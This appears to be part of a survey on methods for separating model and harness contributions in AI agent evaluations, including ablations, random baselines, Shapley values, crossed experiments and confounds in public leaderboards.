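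Lou and colleagues varied which model wrote the tools and found that the tools mainly helped models weaker than the one that wrote them. On WebArena's shop-administration site, GPT-5-nano succeeded on 9.9% of tasks without tools, 12.1% with tools from GPT-4o, 16.5% with tools from GPT-5-mini and 17.6% with tools from GPT-5. GPT-5 gained about one point from its own tools. A tool can therefore contain work that a stronger model did in advance, and a weak model that improves with it is partly relying on the stronger model's ability. An ablation would correctly attribute the gain to the tools, but it would not show that some of the ability came from the stronger model.

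Some tasks require a tool. A model cannot know today's share price without looking it up. In olympiad geometry, too, GPT-4 without a deduction program solved none of 30 problems in an early test, while the deduction program alone solved 14.

### Tools that stayed within reach

An ablation can show what a component contributes only if it actually removes that component. *International Joint Testing Exercise* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes tests by government AI institutes and their partners in which agents lost a tool during hacking challenges. The agents normally had one tool for running Python programs and others for running commands in Bash, the text interface to the operating system. The testers removed one kind of tool from the harness at a time but left both Python and Bash installed on the computer.

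Success rates fell only slightly, because the two models quickly found workarounds. They ran Bash commands from inside Python programs when the Bash tools were removed, and started Python from Bash when the Python tool was removed. The experiment therefore measured the value of convenient access to Python or Bash, which is much smaller than the value of being able to run code at all.

On one of the two benchmarks, removing the Python tool increased token use by a factor of 13 for one model and 120 for the other. Under a tighter token limit, the agents could have failed without the tool, which would have made it look essential. Some of the increase was an artifact of the setup, because the prompts still listed the missing tools and the agents sometimes tried to call them. Seah and colleagues recommend that future tests remove tools more thoroughly, for example by uninstalling Python or blocking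 Bash commands from within it.

### Replacing the model in a geometry program

Researchers can also replace only the language model with something simpler, such as a program that chooses at random. If random choices do as well, the model's choices were not the reason for the score.

AlphaGeometry, which Google DeepMind published in 2024, is a good test case because its language model has one narrow task. A conventional program called a deduction engine first derives every fact it can from the figure. Many olympiad proofs need a point that the problem does not mention, and the survey *AI for Mathematics* (2026) explains that pure deduction cannot introduce one. When the engine cannot complete the proof, the language model proposes a point and the engine runs again.

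In *Solving olympiad geometry without human demonstrations*, Trinh, Wu and colleagues (2024) changed the source of the extra points and counted how many of 30 problems the system solved.

| Source of extra points | Problems solved |
|---|---|
| None, engine alone | 14 |
| GPT-4 | 15 |
| Human-designed rules | 18 |
| AlphaGeometry's model without pretraining | 21 |
| AlphaGeometry's full model | 25 |

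The language model's measured contribution depends on what replaces it. The engine could solve 14 of the 25 problems without any language model, so the model added 11. Compared with human-designed rules that had a similar amount of computing time, the model added seven.

Duan, Liang and colleagues (2025), in *Gold-Medal-Level Olympiad Geometry Solving with Efficient Heuristic Auxiliary Constructions*, later tried random points with their own deduction engine and no neural network, and solved 25 of the 30 problems. With rules that favour points where several lines or circles meet, they solved 28. They credited AlphaGeometry with 24 because they found an error in one of its published proofs.

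This shows that the 11 extra problems are weak evidence of learned geometric insight, since blind search can reach a similar total. It doesn't show that AlphaGeometry's model was no better than chance, because Duan and colleagues had also built a new engine. The new engine ran about 20 times faster and could recognise when two differently defined points were the same. On its own it solved 15 problems, only one more than the old engine, but its speed allowed many more attempts in the same time.

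They also compared the methods on 409 new problems, giving each method roughly the same number of engine runs. AlphaGeometry solved 177, random points 204 and the new rules 263. To fit the time limit, the researchers had AlphaGeometry keep only 16 candidate constructions at each stage, instead of the original 512. Random points did better than AlphaGeometry only on easier problems. On problems rated 4 or higher on a seven-point scale, both solved 15, while the new rules solved 35.

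The comparison between random points and the new rules is the cleanest, because both used the same engine and the same number of attempts. It shows that good proposals matter. How good AlphaGeometry's proposals were is still an open question, which could be answered by running its model with the new engine. Trinh and colleagues found that the original system still solved 21 of the 30 problems with less than 2% of its usual search budget, which gives some reason to expect a decent result. Its successor, AlphaGeometry2, has several language models and a faster engine, and solves all 30.

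### Replacing the search around the model

In code evolution, a harness prompts a model to write programs, tests them, and feeds the best ones back to the model to improve. Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve used this approach to improve several mathematical bounds. In *Simple Baselines are Competitive with Code Evolution*, Gideoni, Risi and Gal (2026) kept the model but replaced the evolutionary search with simple baselines.

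Their simplest baseline asks the model for many independent programs and keeps the best. A second baseline shows the model a random selection of earlier programs that ran without errors, whether or not they scored well. The researchers compared both with ShinkaEvolve, an open system similar to AlphaEvolve, on nine mathematical problems with a budget of $20 per problem. Independent sampling matched or beat ShinkaEvolve on four problems, and the second baseline did so on six, with two ties in each count.

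If plain resampling does about as well as an elaborate search, more of the credit belongs to the model and to the way people set up the problem. Gideoni and colleagues measured the effect of the set-up directly. For one inequality, where a smaller bound is better, all the search methods improved the best earlier result from 0.3523 to 0.3521. The researchers then rewrote the problem so that programs could search a wider class of functions, and every method reached 0.3482. On a circle-packing problem, ShinkaEvolve found the best known result in all three runs with a prompt containing many expert hints, but in one of three runs with a plain prompt.

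The mathematical comparison gives the baselines a slight advantage. They always used Gemini 2.5 Pro, while ShinkaEvolve divided its calls between that model and two cheaper ones and got only one run per problem. The baselines did not come close to AlphaEvolve on every problem. On one where higher is better, they reached 438 and AlphaEvolve reached 593, but AlphaEvolve probably had a much larger budget, and it had more expert knowledge built in.

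Feedback from earlier attempts helped on other tasks, even if a sophisticated method for choosing which programs to improve did not. Across ten machine-learning competitions, independent sampling matched or beat a specialised agent called AIDE in only two, while the baseline that showed the model earlier programs did so in six.

Gideoni and colleagues also examined systems that search for better harnesses automatically. These systems try many arrangements of calls on a small set of competition mathematics problems and keep the highest scorer. On new problems, all the selected arrangements did worse than a simple majority vote. Scores on so few problems were noisy, so the search had largely picked arrangements that had scored well by chance. When the researchers retested the most promising candidates more thoroughly before choosing one, even sampling arrangements independently produced one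 about as good as a vote over ten answers.

### Forecasting without the language model

The most complete removal comes from an older study of a different use of language models, predicting series of numbers such as electricity use and road traffic. Several teams adapted GPT-2 and LLaMA for this in 2023 and 2024. Tan, Merrill and colleagues (2024), in *Are Language Models Actually Useful for Time Series Forecasting?*, took three of these systems and made three simpler versions of each. They removed the language model in one version and replaced it with a single small neural-network layer or block in the other two. The researchers then trained the simpler versions so the remaining parts could adjust to the language model's absence.

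Thirteen datasets and two measures of error gave 26 comparisons for each system. At least one of the three simpler versions beat the original in all 26 for Time-LLM, 22 for CALF and 19 for OneFitsAll. If the original and the three simpler versions were equally good, one of the simpler versions would come first in about 19 or 20 of the 26 comparisons by chance. The result for OneFitsAll therefore suggests that the language model made no difference, while the result for Time-LLM suggests that it made performance worse.

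Two further tests support the same conclusion. Replacing the language model's learned weights with random ones did not make the forecasts worse, so whatever it had learned from text was not helping. Shuffling the input numbers also made no appreciable difference, although a sequence model should be able to use their order. The language model's share of the performance in these systems was close to zero, and the simpler versions took far less computation. These results come from early models that processed encoded numbers, and have little bearing on a current model that reads a question and writes a program to make the forecast.

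### Dividing credit between two modules

When a system has several parts, such as an agent with a planner and a code interpreter, removing them one at a time can give shares of its performance that do not add up to the total.

| Parts present | Score |
|---|---|
| Neither | 20% |
| Planner only | 30% |
| Interpreter only | 40% |
| Both | 70% |

The interpreter and planner together add 50 points. Removing the interpreter from the full agent lowers the score by 40 points, and removing the planner instead lowers it by 30. These losses sum to 70 points, more than the two parts add together.

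The excess arises because each part adds more to the score when the other is present. If a researcher removes the interpreter first and then the planner, the score falls from 70% to 30% to 20%, so the interpreter gets credit for 40 points and the planner for 10. In the opposite order, the score falls from 70% to 40% to 20%, so the planner gets credit for 30 points and the interpreter for 20. Both splits add up to the full 50-point drop, and nothing in the data favours either one.

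The Shapley value, which comes from the theory of cooperative games, settles the matter by averaging over all the orders. The interpreter gets (40 + 20) / 2 = 30 points and the planner gets (10 + 30) / 2 = 20. For n modules, the value of module i is

φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S with i) − v(S) ]

Here S is a set of modules that does not include i, |S| is the number of modules in it, and v(S) is the system's score when only those modules are present. The sum runs over every such set. The fraction is the share of all orderings of the modules in which exactly those in S come before i.

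Shapley values are particularly useful when parts can replace each other, as Bash and Python did in the hacking tests. Suppose an agent scores 10% with neither tool, 60% with either one and 62% with both. Removing one tool from the full agent lowers the score by only 2 points, which makes both look nearly worthless. The Shapley value of each tool is 26 points, the average of the 50 points it adds when it is the first tool and the 2 points it adds when it is the second.

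Averaging is still a convention for sharing credit. In the planner example, 20 of the 50 points exist only when the planner and interpreter are both present, and the Shapley value splits those 20 equally because it treats the two parts alike. Someone deciding whether to buy the interpreter for an agent that already has the planner needs to know that it would add 40 points, and the average of 30 understates that gain.

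### Shapley values for language-model agents

In *Who's the MVP?*, Yang, Huang and colleagues (2025) applied the method to agents with four modules, one each for planning, reasoning about the situation, choosing actions and reflecting on failures. A weak model, Llama3-8B, ran all four by default, and the researchers replaced it with a stronger model in one or more modules rather than removing any. Two options for each module give 16 combinations, and the researchers ran all of them for nine models. They call the resulting benchmark CapaBench.

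The table gives the results for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, with Shapley values in percentage points.

| Task | Llama in every role | Claude in every role | Planning | Reasoning | Action | Reflection |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 18.0% | 83.4% | 3.8 | 13.1 | 44.2 | 4.2 |
| Theorem proving | 5.5% | 85.3% | 1.2 | 5.7 | 66.0 | 6.9 |
| Operating-system tasks | 1.0% | 60.8% | 7.8 | 45.8 | 7.1 | −0.8 |
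| Robot cooperation | 8.9% | 92.6% | 11.4 | 38.8 | 31.9 | 1.7 |

The four values in each row add up to the total improvement, apart from rounding. Claude's advantage came mostly from the action module in mathematics and from the reasoning module on operating-system tasks. Order mattered here too. With Llama in every role, the score on the algebra problems was 21.6%. Using Claude only for planning lowered it to 18.4%, probably because Llama could not carry out Claude's plans. Adding Claude's action module raised it to 63.2%, and adding its reasoning module raised it to 78.0%.

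These values measure how much better Claude is than Llama3-8B in each role, not how much each role matters. If both models planned equally well, planning would get a value of zero even in a task that requires a plan. To check how much the choice of default model matters, Yang and colleagues repeated the robot task with GPT-3.5 Turbo as the default. The values changed, but for reasoning, the two versions still agreed on which of two models was better in 92% of pairs. For reflection, they agreed in only 58%, hardly more than the 50% expected by chance.

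Choosing models by their Shapley values also does not reliably produce the best agent. Yang and colleagues used the values to choose a model for each role. On the shopping tasks, the mixture scored 43.3%, compared with 37.5% for the best single model. In mathematics, however, the mixture scored 83.8%, while Qwen2.5-32B scored 86.6% when it filled all four roles. A Shapley value averages a module's effect over many combinations, so it may not reflect how well the module works with a particular set of other modules.

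## Experiments that run every model in every harness

Removing or replacing parts of an agent shows what that agent depends on, but a harness that helps one model may not help another. A crossed design tests for this by running every model in every harness on the same tasks.

### Reading a crossed table

Here are invented scores for two models in two harnesses.

| | Harness 1 | Harness 2 | Average |
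|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 40 | 60 | 50 |
| Model B | 55 | 58 | 56.5 |
| Average | 47.5 | 59 | 53.25 |

The model effect is Model B's 6.5-point lead over Model A, averaged over the harnesses. The harness effect is Harness 2's 11.5-point lead over Harness 1, averaged over the models. Neither average describes the individual results well, because Harness 2 adds 20 points to Model A and only 3 to Model B. The 17-point difference between those gains measures the interaction, which is how much a harness's effect depends on the model.

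In this table, the interaction reverses the ranking. Model B leads by 15 points in Harness 1, but Model A leads by 2 points in Harness 2, so which model is better depends on the harness.

### How the choice of systems sets the shares

Researchers often sum up a crossed table by dividing its variance, the spread of the scores around their average, among the model, the harness and the interaction between them. Squaring each score's distance from the average of 53.25 and adding the four squares gives 246.75. Replacing each score with its model's average and repeating the calculation gives 42.25, so the model's share is 17%. Doing the same with the harness averages gives 132.25, or 54%. The remaining 29% comes from the interaction.

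The shares depend on which models and harnesses are tested, so they don't show that harnesses in general matter three times as much as models. Suppose the researchers add a weak Model C, which scores 5 in Harness 1 and 10 in Harness 2. The model's share rises to 93% and the harness's falls to 4%, although the scores of Models A and B haven't changed and Harness 2 still adds 9 points on average. If the researchers instead add a badly connected third harness, in which Model A scores 5 and Model B scores 8, the harness's share becomes 96%.

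The same thing happens with real data. Yao, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Harness-Bench*, ran ten models in seven harnesses on 274 work tasks, such as cleaning sales data or updating a set of records, with partial credit for unfinished work. Dividing the variance of their published average scores gives these shares:

| Systems included | Model | Harness | Interaction and chance |
|---|---|---|---|
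| All ten models, all seven harnesses | 51% | 11% | 38% |
| Without the model Qwen3.8-27B | 71% | 11% | 17% |
| Also without the model Gemma-4-31B | 31% | 28% | 41% |
| Also without the harness Nanobot | 44% | 5% | 51% |

Gemma scored about ten points below the other models, and leaving it out cuts the model's share by more than half. Nanobot had the lowest average of the seven harnesses, and leaving it out cuts the harness's share from 28% to 5%. The last column combines interaction effects with random variation, because each combination attempted each task only once.

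A variance share therefore applies only to the models and harnesses tested. Gaps in points are easier to interpret. For nine of the ten models, scores in the best and worst harnesses differed by 5.0 to 9.5 points. For Qwen3.8-27B the gap was 39.2 points, from 65.1 in OpenCode to 25.9 in Goose. Yet Goose was the best of the seven harnesses for two other models, GPT-5.6 Terra and GLM-5.3-Flash.

Even an interaction of this size may be of limited use to a buyer. Yao and colleagues used some of the tasks to choose a harness for each model, then tested those choices on other tasks. The average score was almost the same as with one harness for all models, but the share of tasks completed in full rose by about 2.6 percentage points.

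### Estimating model and harness abilities together

Simple averages are fair only if every model attempted the same tasks in the same harnesses. Many experiments have gaps, and an average then favours whichever model happened to get the easier tasks or the better harness. A mixed-effects regression corrects for this by estimating all the influences at once. For a task with two outcomes, success or failure, it assumes that

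log-odds of success = model + harness + fit between the two − task difficulty

The odds are the chance of success divided by the chance of failure, and the log-odds are the logarithm of the odds. The regression finds the values that best predict the recorded successes and failures. It is called "mixed" because it estimates a fixed value for each model and harness in the study but treats the tasks as a random sample from a larger pool.

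The log-odds scale matters when models differ in strength, because the same harness effect can produce different gains in percentage points. A harness that adds 1.2 to the log-odds multiplies the odds of success by about 3.3, which raises a 50% chance of success to 77% but a 90% chance only to 97%. The weaker model gains 27 percentage points and the stronger one gains 7 because it has less room to improve.

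Item response models come from educational testing, where examiners need to compare pupils who sat different exams. Here, each language model gets an ability and each task gets a difficulty, and in the simplest version the chance of success depends only on the difference between them. When ability equals difficulty, the chance is 50%. Solving a hard task counts as stronger evidence of ability than solving an easy one. If researchers add terms for the harness and its fit with the language model, the equation becomes essentially the regression above.

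Statistical methods cannot make up for missing comparisons. If every Claude model ran only in Claude Code and every GPT model only in Codex, an analyst could add one unit to each Claude model's estimated ability, subtract one from Claude Code's estimated effect, and fit the data equally well. At least some models must run in both harnesses to separate the two effects.

The Holistic Agent Leaderboard shows how expensive such experiments are. Kapoor and colleagues ran nine models on nine benchmarks, in 21,730 runs that cost about $40,000. Even so, most benchmarks had only one harness, usually written for that benchmark. Four had two, and the researchers had to discard one of those harnesses because of a data leak. The design is therefore good for comparing models within a harness. They found, for example, that o4-mini and GPT-5 both scored 30% on a benchmark of scientific data analysis, though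 o4-mini cost about a fifth as much. They also found that setting models to reason for longer lowered accuracy in most of the comparisons.

The leaderboard later grew, but it still included few models run in more than one harness. *Agent Evaluation Reliability* (Hardy, Azam and colleagues, 2026) reanalyzed the leaderboard and found that it ranks complete systems more reliably than models alone. The paper also lists how many combinations of model and harness each benchmark contains. Only one of 13 models had run in both harnesses on a set of competitive programming problems, and only two of 24 had done so on a sample of SWE-bench. Any estimate of the harness effect on those benchmarks therefore rests on one or two models.

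### A pre-registered experiment on GAIA

*Scaffold Effects on GAIA* (Starace, June 2026) reports a fully crossed experiment that ran five models in each of three harnesses. Starace pre-registered it, publishing the predictions and planned analysis before collecting any data. GAIA consists of questions a general assistant might face, which require searching the web, reading files and reasoning in several steps. In each harness, every model had three attempts at each of 139 questions. Of 6,255 planned runs, 5,907 finished without a technical error.

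In one harness, the model alternates between reasoning and using tools in a simple loop. Another divides the work among a planner, an actor that uses the tools and a rater that sends unsatisfactory answers back. The last has the model write a full plan and then carry it out. The table covers the harder of the two question levels and leaves out runs that a software defect stopped.

| Model | Simple loop | Planner, actor, rater | Plan, then execute | Largest gap |
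|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 31.4% | 50.7% | 24.5% | 26 points |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 52.3% | 74.4% | 71.0% | 22 points |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 55.8% | 83.7% | 82.4% | 28 points |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 69.4% | 75.2% | 86.0% | 17 points |
| GPT-5.5 | 76.4% | 77.9% | 82.2% | 6 points |

Starace had predicted that stronger models would be less sensitive to the harness. In the regression, harness effects differed between models by far more than chance would produce, but they did not generally shrink as models improved. On the easier questions, the gap did shrink as models got stronger within the Claude family, from 25 points for Haiku to 13 for Sonnet and 3 for Opus, but on the harder questions Opus had the largest gap of all.

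The software defect makes the size of these gaps uncertain. Partway through the experiment, Anthropic's service began to return an error code that Anthropic's own software library could not read. This ended 314 runs, all of them Claude runs in the two harnesses with a planner. Counting these runs as failures instead of leaving them out reduces the gap for Opus from 28 points to 14. Leaving them out probably overstates the gap, because the defect occurred when the harness had trimmed web addresses from a long history, and long runs are more likely to involve hard questions.

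A more serious problem is that the harnesses had different tools. The simple loop mistakenly kept its original tools, which included a web browser but no text editor, while the other two harnesses had a web search tool and an editor. Every comparison with the simple loop therefore mixes the effect of planning with the effect of different tools, as Starace acknowledges.

The two planning harnesses had identical tools, so comparing only those two rules out tool differences as an explanation. Opus scored almost the same in both, so its 28-point gap could come entirely from the tools. Haiku scored 26 points lower with a fixed plan than with a rater, while Gemini scored 11 points higher. The harness's effect therefore still depends on the model, but this comparison doesn't support the claim that the strongest Claude model is the most sensitive to the harness.

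Starace also switched off the models' extended reasoning to save money, although the original plan was to leave it on. A harness that requires a written plan may help more when the model cannot reason at length, so the gaps between harnesses might be smaller in normal use, with reasoning on.

### How much of a gap is luck

Starace made three attempts per question, but most crossed experiments run each combination only once, so a difference between two harnesses could be the variation between two runs of the same harness. *What Does a Harness Buy?* measures that variation. Liu and Han ran seven models in Claude Code, OpenCode and the minimal harness mini-SWE-agent, and repeated many of the runs unchanged.

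Repeating a run on 45 hard SWE-bench tasks changed the outcome of 13% of them (the median over pairs of runs). Changing the harness also changed 13%, while changing the model changed 26%. On a larger set of 445 tasks, Liu and Han compared each pair of harnesses on four models. In eight of the twelve comparisons, they could rule out a difference of more than five points with reasonable confidence.

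Some combinations did produce a real gap. With Qwen3.8-27B, OpenCode scored 8 to 9 points below the other harnesses on the larger set. The likely cause is a limit on the length of each reply. When a reply hit the limit, Claude Code prompted the model to continue, but OpenCode did not, and 33 of the 34 runs that ended this way failed. With DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, OpenCode scored 14 points above mini-SWE-agent on the hard tasks, though the two were less than two points apart on the larger set.

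With only 45 tasks, an experiment of this kind detects a 13-point difference about half the time. On open-ended scientific work, chance can also account for much of the variation in scores. When Wiedmann and colleagues repeated their astronomy experiments, 53.9% of the variance in scores came from differences between runs of the same configuration and 46.1% from differences between configurations.

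### Whether stronger models depend less on the harness

Among the ten models in *Harness-Bench*, those with higher average scores tended to vary less between harnesses. But the share of tasks that the strongest model, GPT-5.6 Sol, completed in full still varied by 9 points. The choice of harness can have a larger effect on whether a model finishes the work than on how much partial credit it earns.

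Results from late 2026 are mixed on whether the harness matters less for stronger models. *EverydayBench* (2026) covers 77 everyday digital tasks. GPT-5.6 Luna passed 32% of them in Codex and 13% in Qwen Code, while the stronger GPT-6 Sol passed 39% and 32%, so the gap fell from 19 points to 6. *Zero2Repo* (2026) asks agents to build whole software projects and counts a project as solved only if it passes every hidden test. Changing the harness changed the result by three projects out of 17 for each of GPT-6 Astra, Claude Opus 5.5 and the weaker GPT-6 Sol. These were single runs, and a difference of three projects could be due to chance.

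Stronger models probably show smaller gaps on many benchmarks, partly because they have less room to improve, but the evidence does not justify assuming that any particular strong model has a small gap.

### Why published results seem to conflict

Several crossed studies conclude that the model matters far more than the harness. *Improving Environment-Agnostic Agents* (2026) describes one called Exgentic, in which Bandel and colleagues ran five agent designs with five models on six benchmarks. Among the closed models, the choice of model explained more of the variation in results than the agent design, though the design still mattered for a given model.

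Ríos-García and colleagues reached a similar conclusion in a study of scientific agents that used a test suite called Corral. They first gave each model separate questions on knowledge and reasoning in eight scientific fields, and estimated its abilities from the answers with an item response model. They then used those abilities, along with the harness, the field and the breadth of the problem, to predict success on full tasks. Reasoning ability accounted for 41.4% of what this prediction explained, the harness for 1.5%, and the field and breadth of the problem together for 30.1%.

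In contrast, *Pairing Matters* (2026) found gaps of 28 to 44 points between harnesses for the same model. It ran three lightweight models in six coding harnesses on 100 tasks.

Vats and Golev (2026), in *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents*, found much smaller gaps. They ran two models in three coding harnesses on 50 command-line tasks. Qwen 3.6 Plus scored 48% in Goose and 50% in both OpenCode and OpenHands. MiniMax M2.5 scored 38% in Goose and 46% in the other two.

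The table lists these studies alongside the others, with the CORE-Bench study by Nadgir, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), *Life After Benchmark Saturation*.

| Study | Models | Harnesses | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exgentic | 5 | 5 | Model explained more variation |
| Ríos-García and colleagues | 3 | 2 | Reasoning ability 41.4%, harness 1.5% |
| Vats and Golev | 2 | 3 | Gaps of 0 to 8 points |
| *What Does a Harness Buy?* | 7 | 3 | Mostly under 5 points on the larger set |
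| Yao and colleagues | 10 | 7 | Gaps of 5 to 10 points, one of 39 |
| Starace, harder questions | 5 | 3 | Gaps of 6 to 28 points |
| Nadgir and colleagues | 3 | 4, three per model | Gaps of 8 to 44 points |
| *Pairing Matters* | 3 | 6 | Gaps of 28 to 44 points |

The choice of systems explains much of the disagreement. In one of the chemistry tasks that Ríos-García and colleagues used, the strongest and weakest models were more than 5.3 standard units apart in reasoning ability. Combining such a wide range of models with two similar harnesses has the same effect as adding Model C to the invented example.

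Vats and Golev gave all three harnesses nearly the same system prompt and the same written advice on building, debugging and testing software, which made the harnesses more alike than they would be in ordinary use. If much of a harness's effect comes from good instructions, this removed part of what they were measuring. Their finding of small gaps still holds for the remaining differences, such as tools and the handling of long histories.

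A single model that works badly with one harness can produce a very large gap. Qwen3.8-27B loses 39 points between OpenCode and Goose because of how the model and harness interact. A study that happens to include such a pair will report a much larger maximum gap, and studies with more harnesses are more likely to include one.

These differences do not explain everything. Nadgir and colleagues found their 44-point gap with GPT-5.4, a strong model, and it is far too large to be due to chance.

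### A fortyfold difference in tokens

Vats and Golev also report that OpenCode used about 40 times as many tokens per solved task as Goose. If correct, this would matter more to most buyers than an 8-point gap in accuracy.

The figure is probably too high. For Qwen 3.6 Plus, Goose's total is about 750 tokens per step, which seems far too few for an agent that must reread its instructions and history at every step, so Goose may have reported only part of its use. Yao and colleagues, with other models and tasks, measured an average of 249,000 tokens per task for Goose and 331,000 for OpenCode. Vats and Golev themselves say that differences in token accounting may contribute.

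There is good evidence for smaller differences in cost. Liu and Han calculated the cost of each run from the tokens it used, with one price list per model. The most expensive harness cost under 10% more than the cheapest with Claude Opus 5.5, but three to four times as much with GLM-5.3-Flash, with no detectable gain in accuracy from the extra spending.

### The same model solving tasks in different ways

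Nadgir and colleagues looked at why a harness changes the score. They corrected faulty tasks in CORE-Bench, the paper-reproduction benchmark, and ran three models on the 39 tasks in the new version. CORE-Agent is the benchmark's own harness. The last column shows results with Claude Code for the Claude models and with Codex for GPT-5.4.

| Model | CORE-Agent | OpenCode | Provider's harness |
|---|---|---|---|
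| Claude Opus 4.5 | 82.1% | 82.1% | 89.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 100% | 82.1% | 92.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | 51.3% | 84.6% | 94.9% |

Opus 4.6 beats GPT-5.4 by 49 points in CORE-Agent, but GPT-5.4 is slightly ahead in the other two harnesses. The comparison is imperfect because the researchers used different reasoning settings in some harnesses, but GPT-5.4 had the same setting in CORE-Agent and Codex, where the gap is widest.

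Opus 4.5 has the same score in CORE-Agent and OpenCode, but it solved 12 of the 39 tasks in only one of the two. Some of that difference is luck, since results also vary between repeated runs. Opus 4.5 solved every task in at least one of its three harnesses, although this also gave it three attempts at each.

The logs show that the harness changed how the same model worked. Many tasks require a value that appears both in a program's printed output and in a chart. GPT-5.4 read the value from an image of the chart in 1% of runs in Codex and 56% of runs in CORE-Agent. Reading a chart worked 93% of the time after the paper's code had run properly, but only about half the time when the agent had abandoned the original code or given up.

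Agents also differed in how they dealt with broken code. They succeeded in 95% of runs where they found the cause of a problem and fixed it directly, and in 68% of runs where they rewrote the program from scratch. The gap was about the same on the 26 tasks where Nadgir and colleagues saw both approaches, which suggests that it doesn't arise only because agents rewrite more often on harder tasks. Codex fixed the problem directly in 82% of cases, and CORE-Agent did so in 49%.

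The model and harness interacted because CORE-Agent encouraged approaches that Opus 4.6 could carry out successfully but GPT-5.4 often could not. The benefit of a better model therefore depends on which approach the harness encourages, and no fixed part of the score belongs to the model alone.

### When a gap is mostly about speed

A harness can also look weak because it is slow. Terminal-Bench gives agents tasks to complete at a computer's command line, each with a time limit. *Benchmarks as Software* (Buchanan, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) audited the benchmark and compared the Codex harness with Terminus-2, the benchmark's own simple loop. With GPT-5.4 under the standard time limits, Codex scored about 20 points higher than Terminus-2.

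The researchers then extended the limits to as much as 32 times the original, and most of the gap disappeared. With the smaller GPT-5.4 mini, the gap shrank from 30 points to 5. Under the standard limits, more than half of all failed runs had timed out. The share ranged from 18% in Google's Gemini CLI to 68% in Claude Code.

In Terminus-2, GPT-5.4 could solve most of the tasks that it had appeared unable to solve, but it needed longer, so it would be misleading to call the original 20-point gap a difference in capability. The gap still matters to a company with a deadline, for which Codex is the better choice. The result with extended limits is more relevant to someone assessing what an attacker could do with a model, because an attacker can often wait.

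However, the extended test also gives the slower harness time for more calls, and so more chances to check its work and try again. The two harnesses solve similar numbers of tasks when time is plentiful, but they may use very different amounts of computing. Elapsed time also depends on how fast the provider's servers respond, which is not a property of the model or the harness.

Limits on memory can have a similar effect. *Same Model, Different Harness* (Lewis, 2026) compared two configurations of one coding harness on 169 SWE-bench tasks. The improved configuration raised the number of solved tasks from 43 to 72 when the model could read only about 20,000 tokens at a time, but the two configurations had similar results when it could read much more.

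Faults in the benchmark can also look like harness effects. Buchanan and colleagues repaired 28 of Terminal-Bench's 89 tasks, and some agents' scores rose by more than 10 points. They also describe an earlier repair by the company Z.ai, which found that some task environments lacked software that Claude Code needed to run. Fixing the environments raised Claude Opus 4.5's score from 52.4% to 57.9%. The benchmark's original paper had reported a similar gap, 5.7 points, between two harnesses for the same model.

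### When the harness changes the question

Safety tests add another confound, the format of the answer. Suppose a test measures whether a model will help with a dangerous request. In one harness the model picks from four options, and in another it writes a free reply that a grader classifies. A model might reliably pick the safe option from a list but include harmful details when it writes freely. The difference between the two scores would look like an effect of the harness, even though the test itself differed between the two harnesses.

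*Safety Under Scaffolding* (David Gringras, 2026) is a controlled experiment with six frontier models, four deployment configurations and 62,808 observations. According to Starace's summary, the harness had little effect on measured safety once the evaluation format was held constant.

A small harness effect on answers to safety questions is little evidence that harnesses are harmless for an agent that can send messages or run programs, where the harness determines which actions are possible. The result does mean that researchers who compare safety scores across harnesses need to keep the answer format the same. If they want to study the format as well, they can test every model in every harness with every answer format.

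## Leaderboards and published papers as evidence

Few teams can afford to run every model in every harness, but public leaderboards already hold results for many of these combinations. Readers can estimate a harness's effect by comparing entries that share a model, and a model's effect by comparing entries that share a harness. However, nobody planned these comparisons, so the entries may also differ in budget, settings and tuning, and teams chose which results to submit.

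### One model in many harnesses

*From Question Answering to Task Completion* (Guo, Hao and colleagues, 2026), a survey of agent design, analysed the official Terminal-Bench 2.0 leaderboard. The leaderboard's rules help with such comparisons because every submission attempts each of the 89 tasks five times and may not change the time or memory limits.

Better models scored higher in the same harness. In the simple Terminus-2 loop, GPT-5 scored 35.2%, GPT-5.2 scored 54.0% and GPT-5.3-Codex scored 64.7%. But the same model's scores varied widely between harnesses.

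| Model | Lowest score | Highest score | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 33.9% (mini-SWE-agent) | 49.6% (Codex) | 15.7 points |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 64.7% (Terminus-2) | 78.4% (SageAgent) | 13.7 points |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 58.0% (Claude Code) | 76.4% (Meta-Harness) | 18.4 points |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 59.4% (Gemini CLI) | 80.2% (TongAgents) | 20.8 points |

Twenty models had results in at least three harnesses. The median gap between a model's best and worst harness was 13.6 points, and the gap was at least 10 points for 14 of the 20.

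The gap between a model's highest and lowest scores across harnesses overstates the effect of a typical change of harness, and it tends to widen as more teams submit results. If the scores follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 5 points, the expected gap is about 8 points with three harnesses and 15 with ten. A popular model can therefore look more sensitive to the harness just because more people have tried it.

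Budgets also differ between harnesses. With Claude Opus 4.6, Meta-Harness scored 13.5 points higher than Terminus-2, but it used a median of 755,000 input tokens per attempt, compared with 79,000 for Terminus-2. Meta-Harness also ran out of time on only 7.9% of attempts, compared with 18.2% for Terminus-2, so timeouts could account for up to 10 of the 13.5 points. The survey therefore treats the leaderboard as observational evidence. The public logs record token counts for only 45% of attempts.

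The survey's own table of results on SWE-bench Verified, a checked set of 500 software bugs, shows how easily a public comparison can confuse the effect of the model with the effect of the harness. The table groups Claude Opus 4 with Opus 4.5 and lists 73.2% for the SWE-agent harness and 76.8% for the much simpler mini-SWE-agent. The first score belongs to Opus 4 and the second to Opus 4.5 with extended reasoning, so the gap doesn't show that the simpler harness is better. Opus 4 scored 67.6% in mini-SWE-agent, 5.6 points lower than in SWE-agent.

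### What teams choose to submit

Teams choose which models to pair with their harness. If a team tries four models and submits only the best two, the leaderboard will omit the bad matches and understate how poorly some pairs work. If a team submits its harness only with strong models, those models will also raise the harness's average score.

Uneven tuning tends to widen the gaps between harnesses. According to figures collected by Zhang and colleagues, the software company LangChain raised one model's score on Terminal-Bench 2.0 from 52.8% to 66.5% by changing the prompts, checks and other software around it. The tuned harness scored lower with a different model. If a leaderboard lists this harness beside an untuned one, the gap between them partly reflects LangChain's tuning for one model and one benchmark.

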